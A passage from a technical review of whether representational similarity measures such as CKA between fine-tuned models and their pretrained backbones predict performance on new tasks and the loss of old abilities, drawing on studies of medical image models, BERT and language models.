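Larger language models also change most in their later layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare four models with their backbones and finds the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, for every model and task. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the early layers' weights hardly changed, and the changes grew steadily after the midpoint. Similarity to the backbone also generally fell with depth in all four image encoders that Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues fine-tuned to detect disease in brain scans (*Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, 2026).

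Depth alone does not determine how much a layer changes, however. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning most readily modifies "change-point" layers, which can be identified with CKA. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports large changes in the middle of the network after models learned several tasks in sequence, with CKA there falling to between 0.41 and 0.61.

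A small change in the early layers can also be important. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment that restored a fine-tuned 32-layer model to its pretrained weights four layers at a time. Across five training sets, restoring any group of middle layers left scores between 53 and 60, while restoring the first four layers cut them to between 3 and 54. Wu and colleagues found that the bottom layers can stay frozen, but their upper layers were trained on top of the frozen ones. Restoring early layers after fine-tuning gives the later layers input that differs from what they were fine-tuned on, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

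CKA may also miss changes in the early layers. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a 12-layer image model on CIFAR-10. By CKA, its early layers had hardly changed. They then generated altered images that a given layer of the backbone represented almost exactly like the originals, and checked whether the same layer of the fine-tuned model did too. By this test, the first layers had changed about as much as the last ones. The two methods use different inputs, so a layer can represent ordinary images as before and still respond differently to unusual ones.

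### Does distance from the backbone predict gain on the new task?

The best evidence from a single backbone comes from *When Adaptation Hurts* by Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026). They studied MedSAM, which outlines a structure in a medical image after a user draws a box around it. MedSAM has a 12-layer image encoder and a small decoder that draws the outline. They fine-tuned it on photographs of skin lesions in six ways, each with three levels of error in the training boxes and three seeds, for a total of 54 models. They then used linear CKA to compare each model with the original MedSAM on the same images and boxes.

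The outcome was the change in Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines from 0 to 1. These are the Spearman correlations between similarity to the backbone and that change:

| Part of the network | Skin lesions used for training | Skin lesions from another source | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Decoder layers | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
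| Enlarged image features | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Output layer | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

Similarity was a very weak predictor of performance on the new task, skin lesions. If anything, models whose encoders moved further from the backbone improved slightly more. Haralovic and colleagues caution that their nominal 3,000 observations are not independent, because they share images and a backbone, so the significance tests are only descriptive.

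The next table gives each method's overall CKA and Dice, which show why the result differs so much between tasks. All models were trained and tested with exact boxes. LoRA trains small added matrices, as in Xia's CLIP experiments. Prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to a frozen encoder and also trains the decoder.

| Method | Skin: CKA | Skin: Dice | Ultrasound: CKA | Ultrasound: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
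| No fine-tuning | 1 | 0.907 | 1 | 0.823 |
| Decoder only | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| Prompt tuning, input only | 0.885 | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.811 |
| Prompt tuning, every layer | 0.877 | 0.947 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| All weights | 0.776 | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| LoRA, encoder only | 0.648 | 0.958 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| LoRA, encoder and decoder | 0.569 | 0.955 | 0.789 | 0.778 |

Across the six fine-tuning methods, the rank correlation between CKA and Dice is −0.6 for skin and 0.83 for ultrasound. Six methods are too few to establish either correlation, but the two differ sharply. On skin, the three methods that moved furthest from the backbone scored highest, but all six scored within 1.5 points of one another, so there was little variation to predict.

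CKA also depends heavily on the inputs. The model with LoRA in both parts had a CKA of 0.57 on skin images and 0.79 on ultrasound, although its weights were the same. For this reason, *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) warns against comparing absolute CKA values across datasets.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, tested the claim on a wider range of models: 14 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 18 language models fine-tuned on MNLI. They compared weights instead of activations, measuring the cosine similarity between matching singular vectors (directions into which a weight matrix can be split) before and after fine-tuning. They correlated this similarity with accuracy for different layers and ranges of singular vectors, and found no significant or consistent correlation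 after correcting for multiple tests.

The result counts against a simple, general rule, but the study is a weak test of claim C among models with a shared backbone, because every model had a different one. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90.7%, and much of that range probably reflects differences in the backbones' size and pretraining. The study could also have missed a moderate correlation. With 18 models, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, even uncorrected, and with 14 models it must reach about 0.53.

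Accuracy can be only loosely related to how much fine-tuning changes a model. In the last block of one image model, ConvNeXt-XLarge, fine-tuning changed the singular values by about 1% overall, and accuracy was 90.1%. In another, ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on images and captions, the change was between 77% and 102%, and accuracy was 89.7%.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports that language models whose middle-layer weights changed more tended to improve more, with the strongest correlation about 60% of the way up the network. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but change there correlated less with improvement. In Ding and colleagues' HANS experiment, which used a different reference, similarity was also most predictive around layer 7 of 12. This may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that the layer that changes most is not necessarily the best one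 to measure. Longer training could increase both weight change and performance, so their correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

Some reported links between similarity and performance have much weaker support. In *Continual Pretraining Prostate MRI ViT Encoder for Task Alignment*, Sidiqi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an encoder extra training on outlining the prostate before fine-tuning it to outline lesions. They tested whether the extra training made the encoder's representations more like those of a fine-tuned encoder. At the deepest of four layers, its CKA with a fine-tuned encoder rose from 0.340 to 0.344, and the lesion Dice score rose from 0.248 to 0.253. They treat this as a correlation between similarity and performance, but similarity fell slightly at the other three layers, and differences this small could easily be noise.

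### Does it predict the loss of old abilities?

MedSAM's original training covered more than a million medical images, so its performance on ultrasound and mammograms comes largely from that training, and fine-tuning on skin lesions may damage it. Similarity to the original model in the decoder and output layers predicted this performance well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.76, while encoder similarity barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.09.

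This correlation follows partly from how Haralovic and colleagues measured the outcome. If the output layer hasn't changed, the model draws the same outlines as before, and its change in Dice is zero. Every fine-tuning method made MedSAM worse on these images, averaged over both kinds of image and all levels of box error, so a model that changed less at the output had less room to get worse. If most changes helped instead, we would expect a negative correlation for the same reason.

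The difference between encoder and decoder is more informative, but it partly reflects which parts each method trained. Decoder-only training leaves the encoder unchanged, so encoder CKA is 1 regardless of performance. Haralovic and colleagues conclude that adapting the encoder and leaving the decoder alone is better. The LoRA results support this, since LoRA in the encoder alone lost an average of 0.043 Dice on these images, compared with 0.176 for LoRA in both parts. However, training only the decoder lost just 0.052, and training all the weights had the smallest loss, 0.018, so changing the decoder's weights is not enough by itself to cause a large loss.

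The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible explanation. The runs that trained all the weights used a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods. Their smaller steps may have preserved more of MedSAM's old ability, and would also have kept their representations closer to the backbone.

Zu and colleagues fine-tuned each of three image backbones of the same basic design on five medical datasets. One backbone had learned from labelled ImageNet images, one (OpenCLIP) from images with captions, and one (DINOv2) from images alone. To measure how much general ability each retained, they classified ImageNet images by their nearest neighbours in the fine-tuned model's representation.

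| Backbone | Accuracy on the new task, eye disease | ImageNet accuracy after training on skin lesions | ImageNet accuracy after training on chest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.9% | 71.7% | 41.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 76.4% | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| DINOv2 | 74.9% | 5.9% | 0.7% |

The supervised backbone did better on the new task and kept far more of its old ability. Similarity doesn't explain this difference. After training on skin lesions, CKA with the backbone was generally below 0.4 for the supervised and OpenCLIP models and below 0.45 for DINOv2, which forgot the most. The comparison favours the supervised model because ImageNet was its original training task.

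Zu and colleagues also looked for a correlation within each backbone, using 20 runs on the skin-lesion data. They compared one CKA value per run with ImageNet accuracy and with calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the supervised backbone, individual runs were widely scattered, but they showed a clear linear trend after the researchers removed outliers, grouped runs with similar CKA and averaged each group. For OpenCLIP, CKA correlated little with accuracy and moderately with calibration error. For DINOv2, it showed almost no correlation with either. They don't report the correlation coefficients.

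Averaging makes a correlation look much stronger than it is for individual models. Suppose the correlation across 20 runs is 0.3. Sorting the runs into five groups of four and averaging each group cancels most of the random scatter, which raises the expected correlation across the group averages to roughly 0.5. Estimating how much one particular model has forgotten requires the correlation across individual runs.

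Merlin and colleagues tested a model across the epochs of a single fine-tuning run on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from the new task. Accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images peaked early, around when the later layers were furthest from the backbone. The best CKA-based summary they found was how unevenly the first eight layers had moved, which correlated with accuracy on corrupted images at 0.69 for CIFAR-10 and 0.63 for CIFAR-100. These correlations are across epochs of one run, so the number of training steps could affect both the layers' movement and the accuracy. They also chose this summary after comparing several.

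### Why high similarity to the backbone is ambiguous

A fine-tuned model may stay close to its backbone because the backbone already represented what the new task needs, or because the model failed to learn the task. Similarity is high in both cases, but performance is good only in the first.

Sidiqi and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained prostate encoder to predict PI-RADS scores, which radiologists use to rate how suspicious a scan looks. Its representations barely changed, with an average CKA of 0.998 across four layers. The fine-tuned model's AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, was only 61.4. The same network trained from random weights reached 58.8, and the standard deviations were about 2.5. The researchers suggest that the pretrained representation already suited the task, but the results fit equally well with an encoder that learned almost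 nothing useful. On lesion outlining, where the encoder's CKA fell to 0.34 at the deepest layer, pretraining also gave only a modest advantage over random weights (Dice of 0.248 against 0.216).

When the encoder is frozen, its weights don't change, so its CKA with the backbone is always exactly 1. One of Ergün and colleagues' frozen encoders reached an AUC of 0.914 when distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but only 0.616 when identifying autism. CKA can't predict this difference because it is the same for both tasks.

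Fine-tuning the same encoder lowered the average Alzheimer's AUC to 0.866 because one of the five runs collapsed to 0.616. Without that split of the data, the average is 0.929 with fine-tuning and 0.910 with the frozen encoder, so whether staying close to the backbone appears to help depends on that one failed run.

A very low learning rate has nearly the same effect as freezing. With Adam, a common training method, each step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Phang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for up to 10,000 steps, so a weight could move by about 0.1 if every step went the same way. With a learning rate a thousand times lower, it could move by only 0.0001, and the model would hardly differ from its backbone whether or not it had learned the task.

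A made-up example shows what this does to a correlation. Suppose five runs start from one backbone and differ only in learning rate:

| Learning rate | CKA with backbone | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 60% |
| Very low | 0.98 | 66% |
| Well chosen | 0.80 | 85% |
| High | 0.50 | 80% |
| Too high | 0.20 | 50% |

The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is −1 across the first three runs, +1 across the last three, and 0.1 across all five. Similarity is closely related to performance throughout, but the direction of the relationship reverses, so a single correlation across all five runs does not show it. Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result. Some of the models they collected had nearly frozen encoders or very small learning rates, which kept similarity high regardless of how well the models performed.

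Low similarity is also ambiguous, because a large change can reflect memorisation instead of successful adaptation. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or randomly shuffled ones. The model trained on shuffled labels moved away from its backbone faster and ended up further away, though it had no real pattern to learn.

Two further measurements would help to interpret a high similarity score. Training a probe on the unchanged backbone shows how much of the task it could already do, and fine-tuning with a higher learning rate shows whether the model could have learned more. Both require labelled examples of the new task, which makes similarity much less appealing as a way to predict performance.

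## Experiments that change representations on purpose

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, so a third factor such as the learning rate could explain it. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing similarity or performance directly. If performance depends on similarity, moving a layer's representations away from their original state should change the model's performance, and changing its performance should change the similarity score.

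An experiment can change a similarity score only by changing the activations, and two changes that lower CKA equally may affect the model's answers very differently. Only some of these experiments used models fine-tuned from one backbone. The others can show which differences a similarity score can fail to detect, but not how often fine-tuning produces them.

### Deleting parts of a layer

Ding and colleagues took BERT models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned and deleted principal directions from the last layer's representations, starting with the lowest-variance ones. As they deleted more, they measured how well a probe could classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and how far the damaged representations were from the originals. They counted the damage as detectable once this distance exceeded the average distance between models pretrained with different seeds.

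| Measure | Directions deleted before the damage is detectable | Directions left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%. So the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the deletions.

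This test disadvantages CKA because it removes the smallest directions first, and CKA gives those the least weight. If it removed the largest directions first, CKA would detect the change almost immediately. The thresholds also depend on the baseline. Models fine-tuned from one backbone are usually more similar to each other than models with different pretraining seeds, so every measure would probably detect the damage sooner if the baseline were fine-tuning seeds.

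CKA does better if the task is only to rank the damaged layers. Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of each of ten BERT models, with between 0 and 767 directions deleted, and repeated their rank-correlation test using probe accuracy. Averaged over layers 8 to 12, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. CKA can put the versions in roughly the right order even if its value barely changes. This suggests a fixed cutoff, such as treating any two layers with a CKA above 0.95 as equivalent, is riskier than using CKA to rank models. The correlations are much higher than those across fine-tuning seeds, partly because the number of deleted directions affects both distance and accuracy.

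A probe shows what information a layer contains, but the network may not use all of it. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) examined this difference in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* by removing groups of units from networks. They checked how well several similarity measures tracked the resulting changes in what a linear classifier could read from the layer and in the network's own performance. Every measure tracked the change in the network's performance less well than the change in what the classifier could read.

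A made-up example shows how representational similarity can stay high when task performance collapses. Suppose a layer has two units that carry the same signal, and the head uses only unit 1. Removing unit 1 makes the network fail, while removing unit 2 doesn't change its answers. In both cases, a new probe can still read the signal from the remaining unit, and CKA between the damaged layer and the original is exactly 1. CKA can't distinguish the two changes because they differ only in whether the head uses the removed unit.

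On average, Procrustes distance and CKA did better than regularised CCA measures in Hayne and colleagues' tests, though their advantage was smaller for network performance. But PWCCA did best in the deletion test, perhaps because the tests damage networks differently. Deleting the smallest directions favours measures that give those directions more weight, whereas removing a unit usually affects directions of every size.

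The later layers of a fine-tuned model, unlike those of an ablated model, trained together with the changed representation and could adapt to it. A change that would ruin an ablated model's performance might therefore do little harm in a fine-tuned one. Ablation results are good evidence that similarity measures miss what the head uses, but they don't show how large an accuracy gap to expect between two fine-tuning runs.

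### Changing the score without changing the answers

The opposite test is to lower the similarity score without changing the model's behaviour. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how CKA responds to a large class of simple transformations, including ones that keep the classes linearly separable. In one case, which Klabunde and colleagues describe in their survey, Davari and colleagues took two identical representations and moved the point for a single input in one of them. CKA fell from 1 to almost zero, although a linear classifier could still separate the classes.

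The size of this effect follows from the formula for CKA. As one input moves further and further away, its distance from the others dominates the grid of dot products, and CKA with the original approaches

d² / ((1 − 1/N) × ‖K‖)

Here d is the input's original distance from the average, N is the number of inputs and K is the original centred grid. For a layer with 768 units and 1,000 inputs, this limit is at most about 0.03 if the input started at a typical distance from the average. If the input moves away from the boundary between the classes, a classifier that got it right before still gets it right.

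Other measures can help identify this problem, but Procrustes distance is a poor choice because its rescaled version also rises almost to its maximum. Mean CCA is a better choice because it would stay above 0.998, since moving one input along one direction leaves at least 767 of the 768 canonical correlations at 1. Another check is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that have the largest activations. If the score changes a lot, the original score is a poor measure of how the model represents the other inputs.

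Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network to reach CKA values chosen in advance, and the network's behaviour barely changed. These edits were deliberate, as were the elephant-shaped activations that Braun and colleagues constructed, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything similar.

Another way to lower CKA is to train for it. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained models one after another and penalised each new model for resembling the earlier ones. At each step, the method picked an earlier model at random, ran the same batch of inputs through both models, and minimised

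task loss + γ × average CKA between the chosen layers

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim was to make the models learn different features, so that a group of them would do better on unfamiliar data than a group that differed only in random initialisation.

This worked for image classifiers. Yunis trained them on small ImageNet images, then fitted a probe to the group's representations to classify CIFAR-100 images. Probe accuracy was 35.7% with the penalty and 29.8% without it. The penalised models therefore contained more useful information as a group, though they may not have been better individually.

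The penalty did not help with language models. Yunis trained small Transformers on simple stories and tested groups of six on Simple English Wikipedia. The penalty lowered CKA between the models, but the group's loss was 7.69 with it and 7.68 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Four other versions of the penalty didn't help either.

Yunis concludes that the language models had satisfied the penalty without really changing their predictions. CKA between the two models' gradients, which show how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the task loss, stayed high in the language models but fell in the image classifiers. One possible reason is that the penalty could be satisfied trivially. Each batch had only 64 sequences, while each sequence had 256 tokens with 768 numbers each, so a model could lower CKA by moving information between tokens. But versions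 of the penalty designed to prevent this did no better.

The gradient evidence is suggestive but indirect. At a language model's output, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Both models have the same correct answer, so their gradients are more alike even if their predictions differ. Measuring how often the models predicted the same next token would be a more direct test. An unchanged loss doesn't settle the question, since predictions can change without improving.

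Yunis trained all these models from scratch, so the results don't show how the same penalty would affect models fine-tuned from one backbone. Those models would start with a CKA of 1 and have to become less similar. They might do this by learning different ways to solve the task, or just by changing large features that their heads don't use.

### Changing the answers without changing the score

Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, used a shared backbone to build the reverse case. The motivation was transfer learning. If models with similar representations had similar abilities, a researcher could group them by similarity and test only one from each group on a new task.

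Yellapragada took a single image network pretrained on small ImageNet images, froze it, and trained two heads on its 512 output features to distinguish cats from dogs, one with the correct labels and the other with the labels swapped. A mask hid some of the features from each head, and the share hidden varied between runs. CKA and CCA between the two networks' features, measured before the mask, were both 0.99, but the networks gave nearly opposite answers. The rank correlation between their outputs was −0.95 in the run with the highest accuracy (97.7%) and −0.70 in the run with the lowest (89.5%).

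Swapping the labels produces a trained version of the theoretical case in which two models have identical layers but heads with opposite weights. No one would swap the labels in practice, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuned models with similar features disagree.

Yellapragada found a much closer relationship among ordinary networks. For pairs of CIFAR-100 classifiers with various architectures, CKA had a correlation of −0.75 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs, so networks with more similar features generally made more similar predictions. This did not hold for untrained networks, which assigned almost equal probability to every class and so had nearly identical outputs regardless of how similar their features were.

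Another experiment tested whether the layers after the point where CKA is measured weaken its correlation with output divergence. Yellapragada trained small networks by reinforcement learning to cross a grid, then trained others with a narrow layer of eight units shortly before the output. Measuring CKA at this narrow layer left less room for the rest of the network to treat similar features differently. The average correlation between CKA and divergence strengthened slightly, from −0.72 to −0.78. It strengthened in 10 of the 12 combinations of training and test grids and weakened in the other two, both of which involved networks trained on the largest grid. This modestly supports comparing models close to the output to predict agreement, though many pairs with the same CKA still differed in how closely their outputs agreed.

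### Holding a model close to its backbone

The most direct test of claim C is to fine-tune the same backbone with and without pressure to keep its representations similar to the original ones. *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with the image model ViT-B/16 on five medical datasets. It compares ordinary fine-tuning with two methods designed to preserve the backbone's last-layer representation.

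The simpler method adds a CKA penalty to the training objective:

0.8 × task loss + 0.2 × (1 − CKA with the backbone)

The other method, RepSim, is cheaper to compute. It compares covariance matrices, which record how much the layer's units vary and how they vary together:

task loss + ‖Σ − QᵀΣ₀Q‖²

Σ is the covariance matrix of the fine-tuned layer, Σ₀ is the backbone's, and Q is a rotation that the method learns during training.

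The table shows each method's average over three runs. The average score combines accuracy on three datasets with mean average precision on the other two, a measure for images that can have several labels.

| Method | Average score | Average CKA with backbone | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights | 72.02 | 0.52 | 84.63% | 0.32 |
| RepSim | 71.03 | 0.68 | 83.95% | 0.60 |
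| CKA penalty | 68.79 | 0.76 | 83.20% | 0.75 |
| Train only the head | 61.41 | 1 | 73.57% | 1 |
| Train from random weights | 50.96 | 0.45 | 66.91% | 0.36 |

RepSim raised average CKA by 0.16, while accuracy fell by about one point. On skin lesions, accuracy fell by 0.68 points, which is less than the standard deviation across RepSim's runs (0.80), so the drop may be noise. The CKA penalty more than doubled CKA on the same dataset, from 0.32 to 0.75, and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Last-layer similarity to the backbone can therefore vary widely with little effect on performance on the new task, which helps explain why it predicts that performance poorly.

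The CKA penalty reduced the score by 6.7 points on both datasets with multiple labels per image, but by an average of only 0.9 points on the three single-label datasets. CKA rose by just 0.04 on one of the multi-label datasets, chest X-rays, while average CKA on the single-label datasets rose from 0.47 to 0.81. So the size of the increase in similarity doesn't indicate how much performance will drop.

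On two datasets, the models trained from random weights ended up more similar to the pretrained backbone than the models fine-tuned from it, yet they were less accurate. On skin lesions, their last-layer CKA with the backbone was 0.36 against 0.32, and their accuracy was about 18 points lower. On images of colon tissue, their CKA was 0.67 against 0.58, and their accuracy was about 10 points lower. This is even clearer evidence that last-layer CKA can fail to show how much fine-tuned models benefit from the backbone.

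RepSim does not isolate the effect of similarity. Because Q can be any rotation, the penalty reaches zero whenever the two layers have principal directions of the same sizes, even if those directions separate different inputs. Randomly shuffling which representation belongs to which image would therefore leave the penalty unchanged but greatly reduce CKA. RepSim may raise CKA by discouraging the model from shrinking features that the new task doesn't need. The direct CKA penalty is the cleaner test of similarity, although it also gives the task loss less weight.

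Zu and colleagues argue that keeping the representation similar also preserves the backbone's ability to generalise. Their main evidence is sharpness, which measures how much the task loss rises after a small change to the weights. Average sharpness was 42% lower with RepSim than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, more than four-fifths of that drop came from a single dataset of eye images, and low sharpness is only indirect evidence of good performance on other tasks. Retesting the models on ImageNet would better show whether forced similarity reduces forgetting.

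They also combined RepSim with methods that train only a small part of the network. With LoRA, CKA and accuracy both rose slightly. With AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable modules, CKA rose from 0.52 to 0.74, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. Using RepSim to increase similarity can therefore affect accuracy differently even within one backbone, depending on which weights are trainable.

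### Where layers change and where they matter

A layer-by-layer comparison with the backbone shows which layers' representations changed most during fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tests whether those layers are also the most important for the task. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

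To find the parts that matter, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. They ran each model on a normal input and on a corrupted copy that hid the key information, for example by masking "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". They then estimated how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if a given edge carried its value from the corrupted run:

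importance = |average of (gradient × change in activation)|

The gradient shows how sensitive the preference is to that activation, so this formula estimates the effect of every edge without a separate experiment for each. The researchers checked the estimates by replacing the values on the 400 most important edges. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they replaced 400 random edges. The method finds edges that matter more than average, but the large effect of random replacements means that many other edges matter too.

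The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers that changed most. Changes in attention followed a different pattern for each model and task, unlike the drop in CKA near the end of the network. According to the study, the size of internal change was only weakly correlated with causal importance.

This is direct evidence about fine-tuned models and their own backbones, but a layer's importance is different from how much fine-tuning changed it. A layer may be essential because it does something the backbone could already do, in which case fine-tuning need not change it. The importance score includes this inherited ability. To find out which changes produced the improvement, researchers would need to undo the changes in one layer at a time and measure how much of the gain disappears. The earlier experiment that restored groups of layers to their pretrained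 weights came close to this, and it also suggested that small changes can matter.

The researchers also tried to reduce forgetting. Fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. They therefore froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. In all nine reported combinations of model and tasks, this gave relative gains of 2% to 84% on the other task compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain was for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on question answering and tested on translation.

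Part of this benefit may come from training fewer weights. A fairer control would freeze the same number of components chosen at random. If freezing the shared components still worked better, that would suggest a more useful version of claim C, in which retention depends on whether particular components stay close to the backbone. An average over whole layers could easily miss changes in those components.

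## Comparisons of models that do not share a backbone

Much of the evidence that similar models perform similarly comes from models pretrained separately. These models range from excellent to nearly useless, so their performance varies far more than that of models fine-tuned from one backbone. But they also differ in size, training data and objective, and sharing any of these could make two models both alike and equally good.

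### Stronger models are more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that good models resemble one another. It argues that networks are converging on one shared representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image models: 17 vision transformers of various sizes, 60 convolutional networks trained on a wide range of real and synthetic images, and one network with random weights. It uses probes to test each model on 19 classification tasks, and counts a task as solved if the model reaches at least 80% of the best model's performance. It measures the similarity of two models by how many of the 10 nearest neighbours they share for each of 1,000 photographs of places. The models that solved the most tasks were the most similar to one another,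 while the weak models varied much more.

This supports claim B, that models closer to the best one score better. But it counts against claim A among weak models, as Ding and colleagues expected when they designed their test.

However, the groups differed in training data as well as capability. Many of the convolutional networks were trained only on synthetic images. Models trained on photographs probably do better on most of the tasks, and they may also represent new photographs similarly to one another because their training data included similar images. Training data could therefore explain part of the result.

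Huh and colleagues also compared language models with image models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of the captions resembled an image model's representation of the pictures. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's 10 nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for a single pair of layers, and somewhat more here because the researchers kept the best-matching pair. The resemblance therefore exceeded chance but was far from complete. The trend was clear when the measure counted only close neighbours but less conclusive as the measure approached CKA. After a later recalibration for model size, little of the trend remained in global measures like CKA.

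Their most direct test of whether similarity predicts performance used DINOv2, an image model, as the reference. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2 scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This is an unusual version of claim B, since the reference can't do either task and can be found without labels for them. But larger language models tend to be both better at these tasks and more similar to DINOv2, so size alone could produce the correlation.

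Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and deep networks favour simple solutions. The first reason applies poorly to models fine-tuned on a single task, and they acknowledge that special-purpose systems might not converge. In their own results, for example, CLIP models resembled language models less after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. A fine-tuned model can therefore move away from the supposed shared representation while learning its task.

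### Choosing a backbone by similarity

In *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, Dwivedi and Roig (2019) used a much better controlled set of models from Taskonomy, a project that trained a separate network for each of many visual tasks on the same collection of indoor photographs. All the encoders had the same architecture, so the differences between them came mostly from the task.

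Dwivedi and Roig compared the encoders with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They ran 500 images through each encoder and computed how different the activations were for every pair of images, which gave a list of 124,750 numbers per encoder. The similarity of two encoders was the rank correlation between their lists. Like CKA, RSA compares how two models relate the inputs to one another, but its score uses only ranks, so a few very large values can't dominate it.

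Taskonomy had already measured how well each encoder transferred to other tasks by feeding its output to a new network trained on the new task. For each of 17 tasks, Dwivedi and Roig checked whether encoders transferred better if they were more similar to the one trained directly on that task. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer performance averaged 0.76. The most similar encoder was the best one for 7 of the 17 tasks and among the best five for 16. Picking one of the 16 candidates at random for each task would find the best encoder about once and one of the best five about five times.

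They then tried a new task, dividing the photographs in the Pascal VOC dataset into labelled regions. They trained a small network on this task, ranked the Taskonomy encoders by their similarity to that network, and fine-tuned several of them. The table lists the encoders from most to least similar. The score, out of 100, measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

| What the encoder had learned to do | Score after fine-tuning |
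|---|---|
| Classify objects | 64.9 |
| Classify scenes | 65.3 |
| Find edges where one object hides another | 65.0 |
| Divide indoor scenes into labelled regions | 64.9 |
| Reproduce the input image | 59.0 |
| Find the vanishing point | 58.9 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 60.8 |

Similarity separated the good starting points from the bad ones, two of which were worse than random weights. It was little help in identifying the best of the four good ones, but they were only 0.4 points apart. It also correctly indicated that the encoder trained on the same kind of task, labelling regions, had no advantage over encoders trained to classify objects or scenes.

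This is strong evidence that similarity can predict performance, but it supports a different claim from A, B or C. Dwivedi and Roig held the task fixed and varied the backbone, whereas claim C is about models fine-tuned in different ways from one backbone. Their method can't rank runs that all start from the same weights and learn the same task. It might still help someone choose which of many models, fine-tuned from one backbone on different tasks, to train further on a new task. That would require labels, since the method needs a small model trained on the new task, though a partly trained one may be enough. A tenth of the way through training, the small model's similarity scores already correlated at 0.88 with the final ones.

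In the first block of the encoder, nearly all the networks were highly similar regardless of their task. Related tasks formed clear groups only at the encoder's output, which was also the input to the new networks in the Taskonomy transfer tests. Models fine-tuned from one backbone should be even more alike in their early layers, so comparing those layers is unlikely to reveal much about which task a model learned.

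### The link depends on the images

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* groups models by their performance on many tasks at once. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests claim A separately on 23 image datasets. The researchers computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 pretrained image models, using up to 10,000 images from each dataset. They also trained a probe on each model and compared each pair's CKA with the difference in probe accuracy. If claim A is right, pairs with higher CKA should have smaller differences in accuracy.

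| Kind of dataset | Number | Examples | Relationship between CKA and accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | 6 | Flowers, pets, cars | Strong |
| Structured | 3 | Textures, facial expressions | Strong |
| Many domains | 10 | ImageNet, CIFAR-100 | Varies widely, weak on ImageNet |
| Specialised | 4 | Satellite images, tissue samples | Consistently weak |

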